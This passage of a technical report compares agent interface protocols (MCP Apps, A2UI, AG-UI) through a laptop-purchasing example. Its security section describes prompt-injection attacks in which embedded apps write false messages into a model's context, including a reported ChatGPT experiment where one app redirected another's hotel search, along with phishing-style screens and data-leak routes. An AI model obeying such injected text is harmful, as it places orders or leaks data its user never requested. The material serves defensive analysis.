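| Post a message | `ui/message` | `window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage` |

Some functions have no shared equivalent. In ChatGPT, a page can let the person choose files from their library or use `window.openai.requestCheckout` to start a payment, a feature OpenAI calls Instant Checkout. A supplier that builds its order page around Instant Checkout needs another way to take orders in Claude.

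A page may also need a fixed web origin (roughly, the address its browser requests come from), for instance because the supplier's login system accepts only known origins. Each host has its own rules for these origins. Claude's example ends in `claudemcpcontent.com` and ChatGPT's in `oaiusercontent.com`, so a supplier supporting both hosts would have to register both origins.

When MCP Apps launched, the Model Context Protocol maintainers promised that developers could offer an interactive experience across widely used hosts "without writing a single line of client-specific code". This is realistic for a configurator that only shows machines and fetches prices. A shop with its own login and payments will probably need some code or settings for each host.

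### Changes since January 2026

The MCP Apps specification has changed little, and in July the Model Context Protocol documentation still listed the January version as stable. By September, the official Python SDK had a module for MCP Apps. The module, described in Model Context Protocol's *apps*, adds the tools and pages to a server and declares that the server supports MCP Apps.

The larger changes came from the core protocol's revision of 28 July. Under its framework for extensions, each extension has its own identifier, repository, maintainers and version number, so MCP Apps can add a message without waiting for a new version of MCP. The host and the server must still both declare support for an extension before they can use it.

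In January, a host declared its support once, in the `initialize` handshake that opened a connection. The July revision removed that handshake, so the example in the MCP Apps specification doesn't fit it. The host now declares support in every request, and can learn which extensions the server supports by calling `server/discover`, as the Model Context Protocol documentation explains. The relevant part of a request looks like this:

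```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
    "extensions": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/ui": {
        "mimeTypes": ["text/html;profile=mcp-app"]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The handshake between the page and the host, which starts with `ui/initialize`, is part of MCP Apps and remains.

Not all hosts switched in July. Anthropic said on the day of the release that support was still rolling out across Claude's products. In August, a compatibility table by Zuplo, which sells API management software, still listed Claude's connectors as using the older handshake. For now, the supplier's server should support both forms.

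The revision also lets a server specify how long a host may reuse a page or a list of tools. This makes the configurator appear faster, but an old page can call a server that has since changed. If the supplier renames `price_configuration` on Monday and a host keeps Friday's page until Tuesday, the price won't update when the employee clicks 32 GB. The supplier should keep the old tool until every copy of the old page has expired. The revision also allows `structuredContent`, which previously had to be an object, to be any JSON value, such as a list. A page that expects an object with a `quantity` field would fail if the server started sending a list of laptops.

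The revision also removed a server's ability to resend messages that the host missed when a connection broke. According to Model Context Protocol's changelog, the host now loses the pending request and has to send it again under a new number. If the connection breaks just after the page has called `place_order`, the supplier may already have accepted the order for the three laptops, and the new request number won't show that the second call is a repeat. The page should therefore create an idempotency key before the first attempt and include it in the tool's arguments.

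## Component descriptions or executable code

Google contrasts A2UI with MCP Apps by describing the first as data and the second as prebuilt web pages. This mixes two questions. One is whether the application receives a description to draw or code to run, and the other is whether a developer prepared the interface or a model composes it during the conversation. Any combination is possible. For example, a model can write a complete web page from scratch, and Google's launch text for A2UI includes the option of an agent filling a ready-made template with values.

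Suppose the purchasing agent has proposed three laptops at 1,200 euros each, and the employee asks what they would cost with an extended warranty if the company kept them for five years. The answer could come in any of these forms:

| | A developer prepared it | A model composes it now |
|---|---|---|
| **The application receives data** | The application's own cost calculator, or an A2UI template, filled with the agent's figures | An A2UI card with a slider for the years and a total |
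| **The application receives code** | The supplier's warranty page, delivered through MCP Apps | A web page with a slider and a chart, written for this question |

The calculator counts as data because the agent sends only its name and the prices. The company's developers wrote the code that draws the calculator, and that code is already in the application.

Some systems fall between component descriptions and executable code. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), discussed below, a model writes code but builds the screen from a fixed library of components. *Software as Content* describes Jelly, in which a model first writes a schema of the objects in a task and their relations, and the interface is derived from the schema. Google's Gemini app has offered two views since November 2025. According to 9to5Google (2025), its "dynamic view" writes code for a custom interface, while its "visual view"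 mostly adds sliders and filters to a magazine-style page.

### What raters prefer

In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had Google's models answer each prompt with a web page. They drew 100 prompts at random from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and removed eight. Two raters judged each pair of results. The raters preferred the model's page to formatted chat text in 82.8% of comparisons and the text in 13.9%. Against pages that freelance web developers had spent three to five hours on, the model's page won 35.3% of comparisons and lost 50.0%.

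Raters saw finished pages, so their ratings didn't reflect the wait, which was often a minute or two. The study also measured only preference, not whether anyone completed a task. On a second set of prompts, which the researchers chose themselves, raters preferred the model's pages to chat text 90.5% of the time. One of those prompts was "is 897 prime?" A rater may enjoy an interactive page about that, but a user who had to wait a minute for it would probably prefer a one-word text answer.

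*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that how often people prefer a generated interface to a chat answer depends heavily on the queries. Claude 3.7 wrote 100 queries, and three annotators compared each pair of answers. The generated interface beat Claude's chat answers by 84% to 12% and GPT-4o's by 69% to 30%. Claude's chat was at a disadvantage because 26% of its answers had included an artifact (a document or small program shown beside the chat) and the researchers removed these. When 76 people supplied 380 queries of their own, the generated interface won only 50.8% of comparisons and lost 41.1%. This second result is probably the better guide to everyday use.

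Annotators in this study rated how efficiently each interface would let them reach their goal, but nobody timed them. Generating an interface could take several minutes, but this probably had little influence on the annotators because they compared finished outputs. Some also called the generated version more professional while accepting that both answers were reasonable. This is a concern in purchasing, where a polished chart can make a doubtful figure look reliable.

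### Whether people complete the task

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tested on a benchmark whether agents can complete tasks, such as changing a flight booking, when the request leaves out some details. The agent looks up what it can, writes a form asking the user for the rest, and uses the answers to carry out the action. A model simulates the user. A task counts as solved only if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

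Across nine models, the system solved an average of 44.7% of 300 tasks at least once in three attempts. smolagents, an agent framework that asks its questions in text, solved 40.2%. One model, gpt-oss-120b, accounted for more than two-fifths of the gain. The two systems differ in other ways besides their interfaces, so the forms may not explain the whole gain.

Unsuccessful interactions with the interface made up 52.0% of the failures analyzed for four of the models. For example, one form allowed only one choice where the user needed several. A laptop form could fail in the same way if it offered one keyboard layout for all three machines and one colleague needed a different one, which the employee could have mentioned in a chat.

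When forms work, they make conversations much shorter. Human reviewers needed 1.2 rounds of dialogue with a form, compared with 3.4 in text. But this test covered only 100 tasks whose interfaces had worked in all three sessions.

*TaskArtisan* (2026) tested generated widgets for data analysis. With the widgets, 10 of 12 participants completed every step, compared with 7 of 12 using chat. Setting up the analysis took longer with widgets, but the repeated steps took 4.3 minutes, compared with 7.8 with chat. The total time was 25.3 minutes with widgets and 21.9 with chat, but the difference wasn't significant. A generated interface therefore seems more worthwhile for a comparison an employee will repeat every month than for a single question.

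An agent can also adapt the screen a person is already using. In *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026), people with this help finished in 182 seconds on average, compared with 242 seconds with a chat assistant. Their accuracy was also higher (100% compared with 91.7%), but that difference could be due to chance.

None of these experiments compares an A2UI card with a model-written page for the same task, so a choice between them has to be based on other considerations.

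### Comparing the options

Accessibility is one of those grounds. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 websites. Automated checks found accessibility faults, including poor colour contrast, in every one, although 80 had a perfect score for working correctly. On 24 rebuilt sites, general accessibility instructions raised the average accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the score for correct functioning fell by 19 points. A small page in a chat might have fewer faults than these whole websites, but nobody would check it.

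Testing code is also difficult when a model writes it on request. *WebUIProof* (2026) has an agent click through model-written pages and run prepared tests. Each test relies on a list of required elements with fixed identifiers, so someone must have specified the page in advance, and nobody has done that for a page that answers a question the employee has just asked.

Prepared pages can be too large for some hosts. nanohub-mcp's *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)* mentions a page of about 6 MB and warns that hosts may refuse large ones. But Google Cloud's *What is Generative UI?* points out that such pages let outside services keep their own visual identity.

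| | Fixed component | A2UI card composed by a model | MCP Apps page | Model-written page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive range | Only what the company's developers foresaw | Any arrangement of the catalog's components | Anything the sandbox allows, for tasks the supplier foresaw | Anything the sandbox allows, for any request |
| Consistency with the application | Full, since it's part of the application | Same components and colours, but the model can arrange them differently each time | The supplier's own look, an advantage according to Google Cloud | Depends on the prompt, through which Leviathan and colleagues could set colours and fonts |
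| Accessibility | The company can test it with screen readers | Inherited from the application, according to Google, though the model can still choose bad labels | Up to the supplier, since it writes the page | Faults likely, going by Huq and colleagues |
| Native mobile apps | Developers build it for each platform | One description serves every platform with a suitable renderer | Needs a browser window inside the app, because it's HTML | Also needs a browser window |
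| Waiting time and tokens | Low, since the model writes only a name and values | Higher, since the model reads the catalog and writes the layout | No tokens for the layout, but possibly a long download, going by nanohub-mcp | Often a minute or two, according to Leviathan and colleagues |
| Testing | Ordinary tests before release | Tests of each component and a schema check of each card, but too many arrangements to test them all | Ordinary tests, repeated in each host because hosts differ | Possible only once the model has written it |
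| What a reviewer can check in advance | Everything except the values | The catalog, but not the card | The page, but not what its server sends later | The prompt, the sandbox and some sample pages |

A reviewer's ability to check an interface depends more on when it was written than on whether it is data or code. Reviewers can check a developer's A2UI template the same way they check a supplier's web page, but they can't check a card that a model hasn't composed yet.

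### How far a description can go

Describing a component as data limits what can go wrong, because the description can't run a script of its own and software can check it against the component catalog. Code has no equivalent check, because no program can work out what every other program will do.

But a valid card can still contain false statements, and the application will display them in the company's own typeface.

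The vocabulary is another limit. Suppose the warranty costs 60 euros per machine for each year after the second. In a model-written page, one line of JavaScript calculates the total for three laptops:

```javascript
total = 3 * (1200 + 60 * Math.max(0, years - 2))
```

For five years, this gives 4,140 euros. On an A2UI card, the company would have to add functions for this, as it did for the order total. If it added general ones, the same formula might look like this:

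```json
{ "@call": "multiply", "args": { "a": 3, "b":
  { "@call": "add", "args": { "a": 1200, "b":
    { "@call": "multiply", "args": { "a": 60, "b":
      { "@call": "max", "args": { "a": 0, "b":
        { "@call": "subtract", "args": { "a": { "@path": "/years" }, "b": 2 } }
      } } } } } } } }
```

This is already a small program, and it is much harder to read than the JavaScript. The company could instead add a function, `warrantyCost`, that its developers write and test. That would keep the card short, but if the employee next asked about resale value, the company would need another function and another release of the application. *ABRA* (2026) similarly criticizes catalogs such as A2UI's because richer interactions often need additional components or application code.

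Supporters of declarative formats can reply that even a long list of approved functions is easier to control than JavaScript. The company decides what each function does and can refuse to add any that contacts a server. This seems right about safety, but it doesn't make the formula above easier to check.

### What code offers, and what it needs

A supplier that wants to reach many hosts has good reasons to send a web page. A page isn't limited to a catalog, and it relies on browser standards that change slowly, whereas A2UI changed its format twice in the eleven months after its launch.

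In return, the host has to run code it can't fully predict, so it needs a sandbox. The sandbox restricts what the page can reach, but it doesn't correct the page's arithmetic. If the model wrote a page that charged for the warranty from the first year, the total would be 4,500 euros instead of 4,140, and the chart would look just as finished. A tested `warrantyCost` function would prevent that mistake, though the agent could still pass it the wrong price.

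Model-written pages are also awkward to adjust. *ABRA* points out that the generated code fixes the meaning of each control, so changing that meaning requires generating the code again. If the employee wanted the slider to count months instead of years, the model would have to rewrite at least part of the page and might change something else.

### Combined designs

Applications can mix these approaches, and Google has published sample code for three ways of doing so with A2UI and MCP Apps.

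The simplest option is to send A2UI over MCP. The supplier's server returns a card instead of a web page. The card can be the same every time or depend on the tool's arguments. The host needs an A2UI renderer, and Google says it is considering an MCP extension for this.

An application can also place an MCP App inside an A2UI card as one component. The company could put the supplier's warranty page in the middle of its own card, above the total and "Approve" button. Google demonstrates this with a game of Pong next to a native scoreboard. The game sends each point to the agent, which updates the score. A newer sample in A2UI's guide embeds a task board. When the user drags a task to another column, the native counters beside the board change without involving the agent.

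Similarly, choosing a five-year warranty on the supplier's page could immediately change the total on the company's card. That total would look like the company's own figure even though it came from the supplier, so the purchasing server should recalculate it before the employee approves anything. It also helps to show where the embedded page begins and ends. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's design system, for example, marks embedded apps as third-party content with a coloured strip along the left edge.

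In the setup described in A2UI's guide, the embedded page has no access to cookies or browser storage, so it can't save a half-finished configuration in the browser. An application's developers can write their own wrapper for embedded pages, but according to A2UI's readme, they are then responsible for the sandboxing.

The third design puts A2UI inside an MCP App, as Alation does for its charts, so that the app can use A2UI even in hosts that don't support it. In Google's example, the app is a text editor. When the user highlights a passage, a model composes suitable editing controls, and the app draws them. The developer can test the editor thoroughly and leave only the controls to the model.

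In part of A2UI's guide, the page calls its server through custom messages such as `ui/fetch_counter_a2ui`, which the host has to translate into tool calls. A host that supports only the standard MCP Apps messages won't recognise them, so a page meant for several hosts should use `tools/call` instead.

The laptop purchase approval should still be a fixed component or a prepared template. A model can reasonably compose a card for questions that nobody prepared for but that need only ordinary controls, especially if the employee might answer on a phone. The supplier's configurator is a good use of MCP Apps, since the supplier knows its products and can maintain one page for several hosts.

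A model-written page would be good enough for the five-year estimate, as long as it can't call any tool that places orders. The employee can check the figure of 4,140 euros with a calculator. If the company wanted to forecast repair costs for 300 machines, a tested component would be better.

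## Security of third-party interfaces inside an agent host

When an employee opens a supplier's laptop configurator in a chat assistant, the assistant's model reads text from the configurator and may be able to search the employee's mail or place orders with the employee's accounts. A dishonest supplier, or someone who has broken into an honest supplier's server, can therefore try to deceive the model as well as the employee. An advertisement in a frame on a news site is also third-party content and can make false claims or link to a fraudulent shop, but its text can't cause the news site to place an order.

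The MCP Apps specification (Salomon et al.) lists five example attacks: a server delivers harmful HTML, or a page tries to escape its sandbox, calls tools without authority, steals the host's data, or deceives the user. The browser is good at containing a page, but it can't determine whether the page's content is true or what a model will do with its text.

### Why the page needs two frames

Browsers separate web pages by origin, and pages with the same origin can read each other's stored data. Barthelet (2026), in *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*, goes through the simpler ways of showing a supplier's page and the problem with each:

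1. The host puts the HTML directly into an iframe. The frame then shares the host's origin and security policy. ChatGPT's policy runs only scripts that carry a one-time code, so the configurator doesn't work. If OpenAI relaxed the policy, the configurator could read ChatGPT's stored data and send it to the supplier.
2. The host sandboxes that iframe so that it has no usable origin. The page can no longer reach ChatGPT's data, but it loses browser storage too, so it can't remember a half-finished configuration.
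3. The iframe loads the page from the supplier's website. This provides a separate origin, but the host has to add every supplier to the list of sites it may embed.
4. The host serves every supplier's page from a domain it controls. This works, but the host has to run a service that delivers other companies' code, which is a burden for a small one.

With two iframes, the outer one loads a small page from a separate domain that the host controls. The page is the same for every app, and it puts the supplier's HTML into the inner iframe. The configurator then has a working origin that isn't the assistant's. If each app gets its own subdomain, a competitor's page can't read what the configurator has stored.

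MCP Apps requires a second frame when the host is a web page, and the outer frame must have a different origin from the host. Desktop applications can use a single sandboxed frame. The specification doesn't require a separate origin for each app, and describes the default origin as "typically per-conversation". A host that took this literally could put two suppliers' pages on the same origin if a user used both in one conversation.

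*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports that the inner and outer frames in ChatGPT share an origin, so the browser's origin rules separate them from the assistant but not from each other. A host therefore shouldn't trust a message more because the outer frame forwarded it. The specification instructs hosts to validate every message from a view.

### A policy for one data source

The frames protect the host's data, but a page could still send its own data anywhere on the internet. The content security policy (CSP) limits this. Suppose the configurator shows how many laptops are in stock and gets the number from one server. The supplier declares that server with the page:

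```json
"csp": { "connectDomains": ["https://stock.laptop-shop.example"] }
```

The sample code in the specification turns this into the following policy, which the browser enforces:

```text
default-src 'none';
script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline';
style-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline';
connect-src 'self' https://stock.laptop-shop.example;
img-src 'self' data:;
font-src 'self';
media-src 'self' data:;
frame-src 'none';
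object-src 'none';
base-uri 'self';
```

The first line blocks everything that the other lines don't allow. The page can run the scripts written into it and contact the stock server. It can't embed another website, and it can't load product photos from the supplier's site, because the supplier hasn't declared an address for them.

The `'self'` in the sample code's `connect-src` line conflicts with the specification's default. If a page declares no policy, that default is `connect-src 'none'`, which blocks every connection. But if the page declares only an address for photos, the sample code produces `connect-src 'self'`, which permits connections to the page's own origin. Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp*, from the reference for the official software kit, gives the stricter rule that a page listing no `connectDomains` gets no network connections. The difference probably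 matters little in a web host with two frames, because the page's own origin belongs to the host, not the supplier. A host can safely omit `'self'` from that line, since the specification allows hosts to tighten a policy but never loosen one.

The stock server must also allow the page to read its responses. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* explains that the CSP controls which addresses the browser lets the page contact, while a separate mechanism, CORS, lets a server specify which origins may read its responses. If the stock server accepts only known origins, its list must include the page's fixed origin. The official example for Claude computes that origin from the address of the supplier's MCP server.

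The declarations can permit more than the supplier intends. To show photos, the supplier adds the photos' address to `resourceDomains`, but the sample code also copies that list into the lines for scripts, styles, fonts and media, which permits scripts from the same address. A cautious host could allow the photos and refuse the scripts.

Development tools can also widen the policy. According to mcp-use's *Content Security Policy*, the framework automatically adds the MCP server's address to the permitted connections. The page can then contact the supplier without going through the host, so the host's log won't contain those requests.

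Missing declarations can break an app. Barthelet reports that ChatGPT's developer mode at one time didn't enforce the CSP, so an app could work in testing and fail after publication. In *MCP Apps open standard migration*, a forum post, a developer describes having to declare the same address again in OpenAI's own format before ChatGPT would show the app's resources. These failures are safe for users, but a developer could respond to them by declaring a whole domain with a wildcard, which the specification allows for resources.

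### Permissions, logs and advance review

A page can request the camera, the microphone, the person's location and the ability to write to the clipboard. The configurator might use the camera to read the label on an old laptop. The host decides whether to grant each request, and the page has to work even if the host refuses.

The page sends messages to the host in a standard format, so the host can log them, and Salomon and colleagues tell hosts to do so for security review. But MCP doesn't require hosts to log tool calls (*ChainWatch*, 2026). The employee can later find out whether the configurator or the model requested an order only if the host logged the call and recorded which of them made it.

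Because servers declare their pages in advance, a host can inspect the HTML before showing it. The specification suggests that hosts look for "obvious malicious patterns", warn people about suspicious pages and keep lists of approved or blocked ones.

These protections bind hosts to very different degrees:

| Risk | The specification's answer | Does the host have to do it? |
|---|---|---|
| The page reads the assistant's data | A sandboxed frame, plus a second one in web hosts | Yes |
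| The page contacts an undeclared address | Block the connection | Yes |
| The page sends data to a declared address | Warn people that the page needs outside addresses | No, but recommended |
| The page imitates the assistant | Mark clearly where the page begins and ends | No, but recommended |
| The page calls a tool without a click | Ask for approval first | No, optional |
| The page posts a message as the user | Ask for consent | No, optional |
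| The page adds text to the model's context | Show the text to the person | No, optional |
| The page changes after review | Compare a hash of the page | Listed among host behaviours, without "must" or "should" |
| The page overloads the computer | Limit its use of resources | No, but recommended |

The specification's binding rules cover what a browser can enforce. It mostly leaves the host to decide how to handle the risk that a user believes a misleading page. When the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol launched MCP Apps, they told users to keep vetting servers thoroughly before connecting them, but someone who connects an app in the middle of a conversation probably won't.

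### Screens that imitate the host

Suppose the configurator displays a box reading "Your session has expired. Sign in to approve the order for 3,600 euros." The host may have sent the page its own colours and fonts, so the box can look like part of the assistant. If the employee types a password, the supplier's code can read it. The CSP won't keep the password from the supplier even if the page has declared no addresses, because the page can put the password in the arguments of a call to one of the supplier's own tools, and the host will deliver the call.

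A false "Approve" button is less powerful because clicking it runs only the page's own code, which can't answer an approval request that the host displays outside the frame. But it can mislead the employee about an action the page is allowed to take. The button might be labeled "Order 3 laptops" while the page calls the supplier's `place_order` tool with a quantity of 30. If the host asks for approval before such calls and shows the actual arguments, the employee has a chance to notice the mismatch.

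The specification recommends marking the page's boundary, but it also lets a page ask the host to omit the border and background around it or to show it full screen. The host can refuse either request. It would be safer for the host to keep a bar with the supplier's name outside the frame in every display mode, and to show real approval requests where no page can draw. Even then, the bar only helps people who know that the assistant never asks for a password below it.

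### Data that leaves by permitted routes

The configurator gets the arguments and result of its tool call, whatever the employee types into it, and details such as the language and time zone. It doesn't automatically receive the conversation, but the model writes the arguments and may include too much from it, such as the highest price the company would pay.

Once the page has a piece of data, it can send it to the supplier in several ways:

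- It can contact a declared address directly.
- It can load an image from a declared address and put the data in the image's URL. This works even if the policy blocks all other connections.
- It can call one of the supplier's tools through the host.
- It can ask the host to open a link that contains the data, which then travels to whatever site the link leads to.

The host can log the last two, but a log records a leak only after it has happened. A warning that the page uses `stock.laptop-shop.example` would also help little, since most people would expect a laptop supplier's page to contact the supplier. A warning about an unknown advertising company's address would be more informative, and hosts could reserve their warnings for such cases.

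Embedded frames deserve more caution because a page inside the configurator brings its own code. According to mcp-use, ChatGPT gives additional review to apps that need embedded frames.

### Text that the model mistakes for instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads as part of a task, and the model follows them. MCP Apps lets a page supply such text directly, either by posting a message in the user's role or by adding text to the context for later turns. The second method is easier to miss because it doesn't trigger a reply. The MCP Apps launch announcement lists the ability to "quietly update the model's context" as an advantage.

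Wang and colleagues tested a similar risk in ChatGPT. They wrote two apps, one that recommended tourist attractions and one that searched for hotels, and connected both to their own accounts. When the user asked about Tokyo, the attractions app gave a normal answer, but also used a documented function to send the model a false message that the user actually needed hotels in Osaka. When the user later asked for hotels, ChatGPT searched in Osaka. The hotel app worked correctly and had no way to detect that the request was false. In a second version, the attractions app got ChatGPT to call the hotel app although the user hadn't asked for a hotel.

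Both versions worked on all six models the researchers tested in May 2026, from GPT o3 to GPT 5.5, although one needed different wording. The researchers ran several conversations for each model but did not report how often the attack worked. The attack also required the user to have connected the malicious app, and the researchers never submitted theirs to OpenAI's store.

MCP Apps blocks a page from directly calling tools that a competitor reserves for its own pages, but this experiment shows a way around that restriction. The attractions app has no access to the hotel app, but the model does, so the attractions app sends its request to the model. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a confused deputy. A delivery-tracking app could similarly send an assistant a message saying that the employee needs 30 laptops, and the supplier would receive what looked like an ordinary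 order.

Wang and colleagues also found undocumented options in the same function that could give an app's message the priority of ChatGPT's own instructions and hide it from the conversation. None of the apps whose code the researchers could analyse used these options. The researchers recommend removing them, which would be easy, but the basic attack works without them. Removing the function itself would break existing apps, since 75 of the 888 apps in ChatGPT's directory used it.

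Consent protects people only if they can see what they're agreeing to. Another undocumented ChatGPT function lets an app put a quotation above the box where the user types. The user has to press send, but ChatGPT shortens long quotations on screen and sends the full text to the model. A host that asks before posting a page's message should therefore show the whole message and the name of the app that wrote it.

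The MCP Apps specification recommends giving the model the `content` of a tool's result and keeping `structuredContent` for the page. In the researchers' tests, when a tool had a page, ChatGPT instead removed the text and passed the structured data to the model. GPT 5.5 resisted every instruction the researchers put in that data, but a host that passes `structuredContent` to the model still has to treat it as untrusted.

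OpenAI received the report on 9 March 2026. It didn't dispute that the attack worked, but classified the report as outside the scope of its program for security reports, which treated prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour. In May, apps could still use the function and its undocumented options. Wang and colleagues argue that this classification misses the cause, which is that all apps write into one shared context with nothing to identify the source of each entry.

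One proposal is to give each app its own context and have the platform check what the app returns. This would stop an app from writing directly into the main conversation. However, the checker would also be a language model, so the app's text could influence it too. Restricting what an app can return would help more in some cases. If a supplier's product configurator could return only a product number, a quantity and a price, it might still return a false price, but it could not add sentences of its own. The assistant would then lose the supplier's explanations, such as why one model costs more.

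In the meantime, the researchers suggest asking the user before the model calls one app's tool if a different app wrote to the conversation last. This would catch the unrequested hotel search. It would also interrupt many legitimate tasks, since users put several apps in one conversation to combine them, and people stop reading prompts they see too often.

Assistants differ in how well they resist such attacks. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) tested seven MCP clients against four kinds of attack that use malicious tool descriptions. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while Cursor was highly susceptible to several of the attacks. The tests didn't involve embedded pages, but a page's text reaches the same kind of model. The supplier's developer can't assume that a configuration safe in one host is safe in another.

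### Pages that change after review

The supplier's server can return different HTML from the same `ui://` address after the host has inspected the configurator and found nothing wrong. Tool descriptions have the same problem. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), MCP has no way to pin a description to a version or identify it by a hash of its content. *ChainWatch* adds that clients have no built-in way to detect a change after the user has approved a tool.

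The specification suggests that the host compute a hash of each page. If the hash changes, the page has changed, and the host can block it until someone has reviewed it. But honest suppliers also update their pages, and blocking a page after every spelling correction would annoy users. If the host accepted every update automatically, the hash would provide only a record that the page had changed.

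The hash also covers only the HTML, so if the HTML loads a script from a declared address, the supplier can replace the script without changing the hash. A host could require all the code to be in the page, which would make the hash cover the whole program, but it still wouldn't cover text that the server supplies later. Wang and colleagues found that some ChatGPT apps already use such text for ordinary purposes to build their messages to the model, so a reviewer can't know from the page alone what those messages will contain.

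### Cards made of trusted components

A2UI avoids some of these problems because an agent sends no code, so there is no script to replace after review. But deception may be easier than with an embedded page, which has to imitate the host application's style. If the supplier's sales agent sends a card with a field labelled "Company password", the purchasing application draws it in the company's typeface, with the same button as its real login form.

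The application can put the agent's name on every card, where the card can't cover or change it. The company can also tell its employees that they will never need to enter a password in a card. Leaving password fields out of the catalog wouldn't be enough, since an ordinary text field can collect a password too.

Images and links in a card can leak data, as on a web page. Suppose the company's own agent reads a supplier's offer that contains hidden instructions. The agent might then compose a card with an image whose URL includes the company's price limit. The application would send the limit to the image's server as soon as it drew the card, without anyone clicking. A link leaks data only if someone follows it. The application can prevent the automatic leak by loading images only from servers the company has approved.

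An interface description can pass a schema check and still be deceptive, so Uddin and Hajira (2026), in *AegisUI*, tried to detect deceptive ones by other signs. They generated 3,000 harmless descriptions and altered others to make 1,000 malicious ones, all of which passed the check. Some contained prompts for passwords or card numbers, some displayed confidential fields, and others had a harmless label on a button that deleted an account. The detectors used 18 measurements, such as the number of components, sensitive words, and mismatches between a button's label and its action.

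On a test set of 200 malicious and 600 harmless descriptions, the best detector caught 148 malicious ones (74%) and wrongly flagged 3 harmless ones. A detector trained only on harmless examples caught 147 but wrongly flagged 39. Mislabelled buttons were the hardest to catch, because changing one label leaves everything else normal.

Uddin and Hajira emphasise that the data is synthetic, and a quarter of it was malicious. If one card in 1,000 were malicious, then out of 10,000 cards the best detector would catch about seven of the ten malicious ones and wrongly flag about 50 others. A2UI also makes one of the signs less reliable. A click on an A2UI button sends the agent an action's name and values from the card, and the agent decides what to do with them. A dishonest agent could call the action `viewOffer` and treat a click on it as an order. The button's label would match the action's name,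 so software that sees only the card couldn't detect the deception. The company's purchasing system therefore has to require its own approval before it pays.

The attack on confidential fields doesn't transfer directly to A2UI either. In *AegisUI*, a chart could connect to an internal salary record. An A2UI component can read only its own card's data model, so it could show the salary only if someone had put it in that model.

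### Disclosed vulnerabilities

Most of the flaws that researchers have reported in these products are ordinary programming mistakes, and the ones below don't involve an escape from an MCP Apps sandbox. A flaw in 5ire (CVE-2026-22792), an AI assistant that connects to MCP servers, shows what happens without proper isolation. According to PointGuard AI, a security company, 5ire displayed outside HTML without sanitizing it sufficiently, so scripts in that HTML could reach privileged functions and eventually let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. The developers have released a fix, and PointGuard AI knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

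For AG-UI, the reported problems are in servers. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, had an AG-UI endpoint that required no login and allowed any website to read its responses. According to GitLab's *GHSA-x462-jjpc-q4q4* (2026), if someone ran such an agent on their own computer and visited a malicious website, the website could start the agent without their knowledge and read everything it returned, including tool results. For a purchasing agent, that could include the company's offers and prices. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-56076* rates the severity at 8.1 out of 10 and lists versions before 1.5.128 as affected.

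AG-UI leaves authentication to each application, so its rules didn't prevent this mistake. Websites open in a personal computer's browser can reach an agent running on that computer unless the agent's server refuses them. A developer who runs an agent only on such a computer may overlook this and think that it needs no login.

Two flaws in Pydantic AI concern the message history that a client sends with each run. The server cleans this history by removing material it shouldn't accept. In one of the flaws, described in the Nixpkgs security tracker's *NIXPKGS-2026-2319*, this cleaning could drop the last message but leave a tool call that the client had submitted, which the server could then execute. The tracker rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10. It is a practical example of a forged history, which a server can't recognise without its own records.

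The other flaw let a client read files it had no right to see, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-54249*. A history can refer to a file by its identifier or its address in cloud storage. Pydantic AI checked ordinary file URLs, but it passed these other references to the model provider unchecked, and the provider fetched the files with the server's credentials, not the user's. An employee allowed to attach a photo of an old laptop might have received the contents of a confidential contract by changing the reference.

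Limits on resource use also vary by host. A faulty configurator could request the stock level hundreds of times a second. nanohub-mcp describes a host that limits the number of calls from each page and reuses the results of identical calls for about five seconds, or for minutes if the browser tab is hidden. This protects the supplier's server, but the employee may return to the tab and see three laptops in stock after someone else has bought them, so the server should check the stock again when the order arrives.

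## Who can start, change or block an action

In the purchasing example, an order for three laptops can reach the supplier without the employee expecting it, even when there has been no attack or programming mistake. Whether someone could have stopped the order depends on which program places it and what that program requires before doing so. The order can go out through a backend tool, a frontend tool, a button in an A2UI card, or a call from the supplier's embedded page.

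### A backend tool reported through AG-UI

The model calls `place_order`, and the agent's server executes it with the company's account at the supplier. The server also sends the browser AG-UI events that describe the call. It sends the arguments before the result, but this sequence doesn't show when the server executed the tool. The server may have placed the order before the arguments reached the browser, or even before it sent them.

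Even if the events arrive in time, the employee may not see them. According to CopilotKit's *Tool Call Rendering*, a tool call appears in the chat only if the developer registers a component to draw it.

The employee also can't change the quantity, because the arguments go from the model to the server without passing through the front end. The server's code can cap the quantity, reject the order, or end the run with an interrupt and wait for an answer. The employee can stop the order only if the server's developer added that interrupt.

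### A frontend tool

With a frontend tool, the last step takes place in the employee's application. The application lists `place_order` among the tools in its run input, with a schema for the arguments. The model can propose a call, but the code behind the tool is in the application. The rules for tool calls in AG-UI sum this up as "the agent proposes, the application disposes". A proposal looks like this:

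```json
{"type":"TOOL_CALL_START","toolCallId":"call-5","toolCallName":"place_order"}
{"type":"TOOL_CALL_ARGS","toolCallId":"call-5","delta":"{\"item\":\"laptop\",\"quantity\":3,\"maxUnitPrice\":1200}"}
{"type":"TOOL_CALL_END","toolCallId":"call-5"}
{"type":"RUN_FINISHED","threadId":"thr-8","runId":"run-1","outcome":{"type":"success","pendingToolCallIds":["call-5"]}}
```

The server must not send a result for this frontend tool call, because only the application can know the result. It must also report the run as a success, not an interrupt, even if nobody has ordered anything yet. "Success" here means only that the server has finished its part. The server often can't know whether it is waiting for something, because many frontend tools only do something on the screen, such as drawing a chart, and the application may never start another run afterwards.

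The list in `pendingToolCallIds` is recommended but optional. If it is missing or empty, the application has to search the stream for calls without a result. An application that relied only on the list could miss the order.

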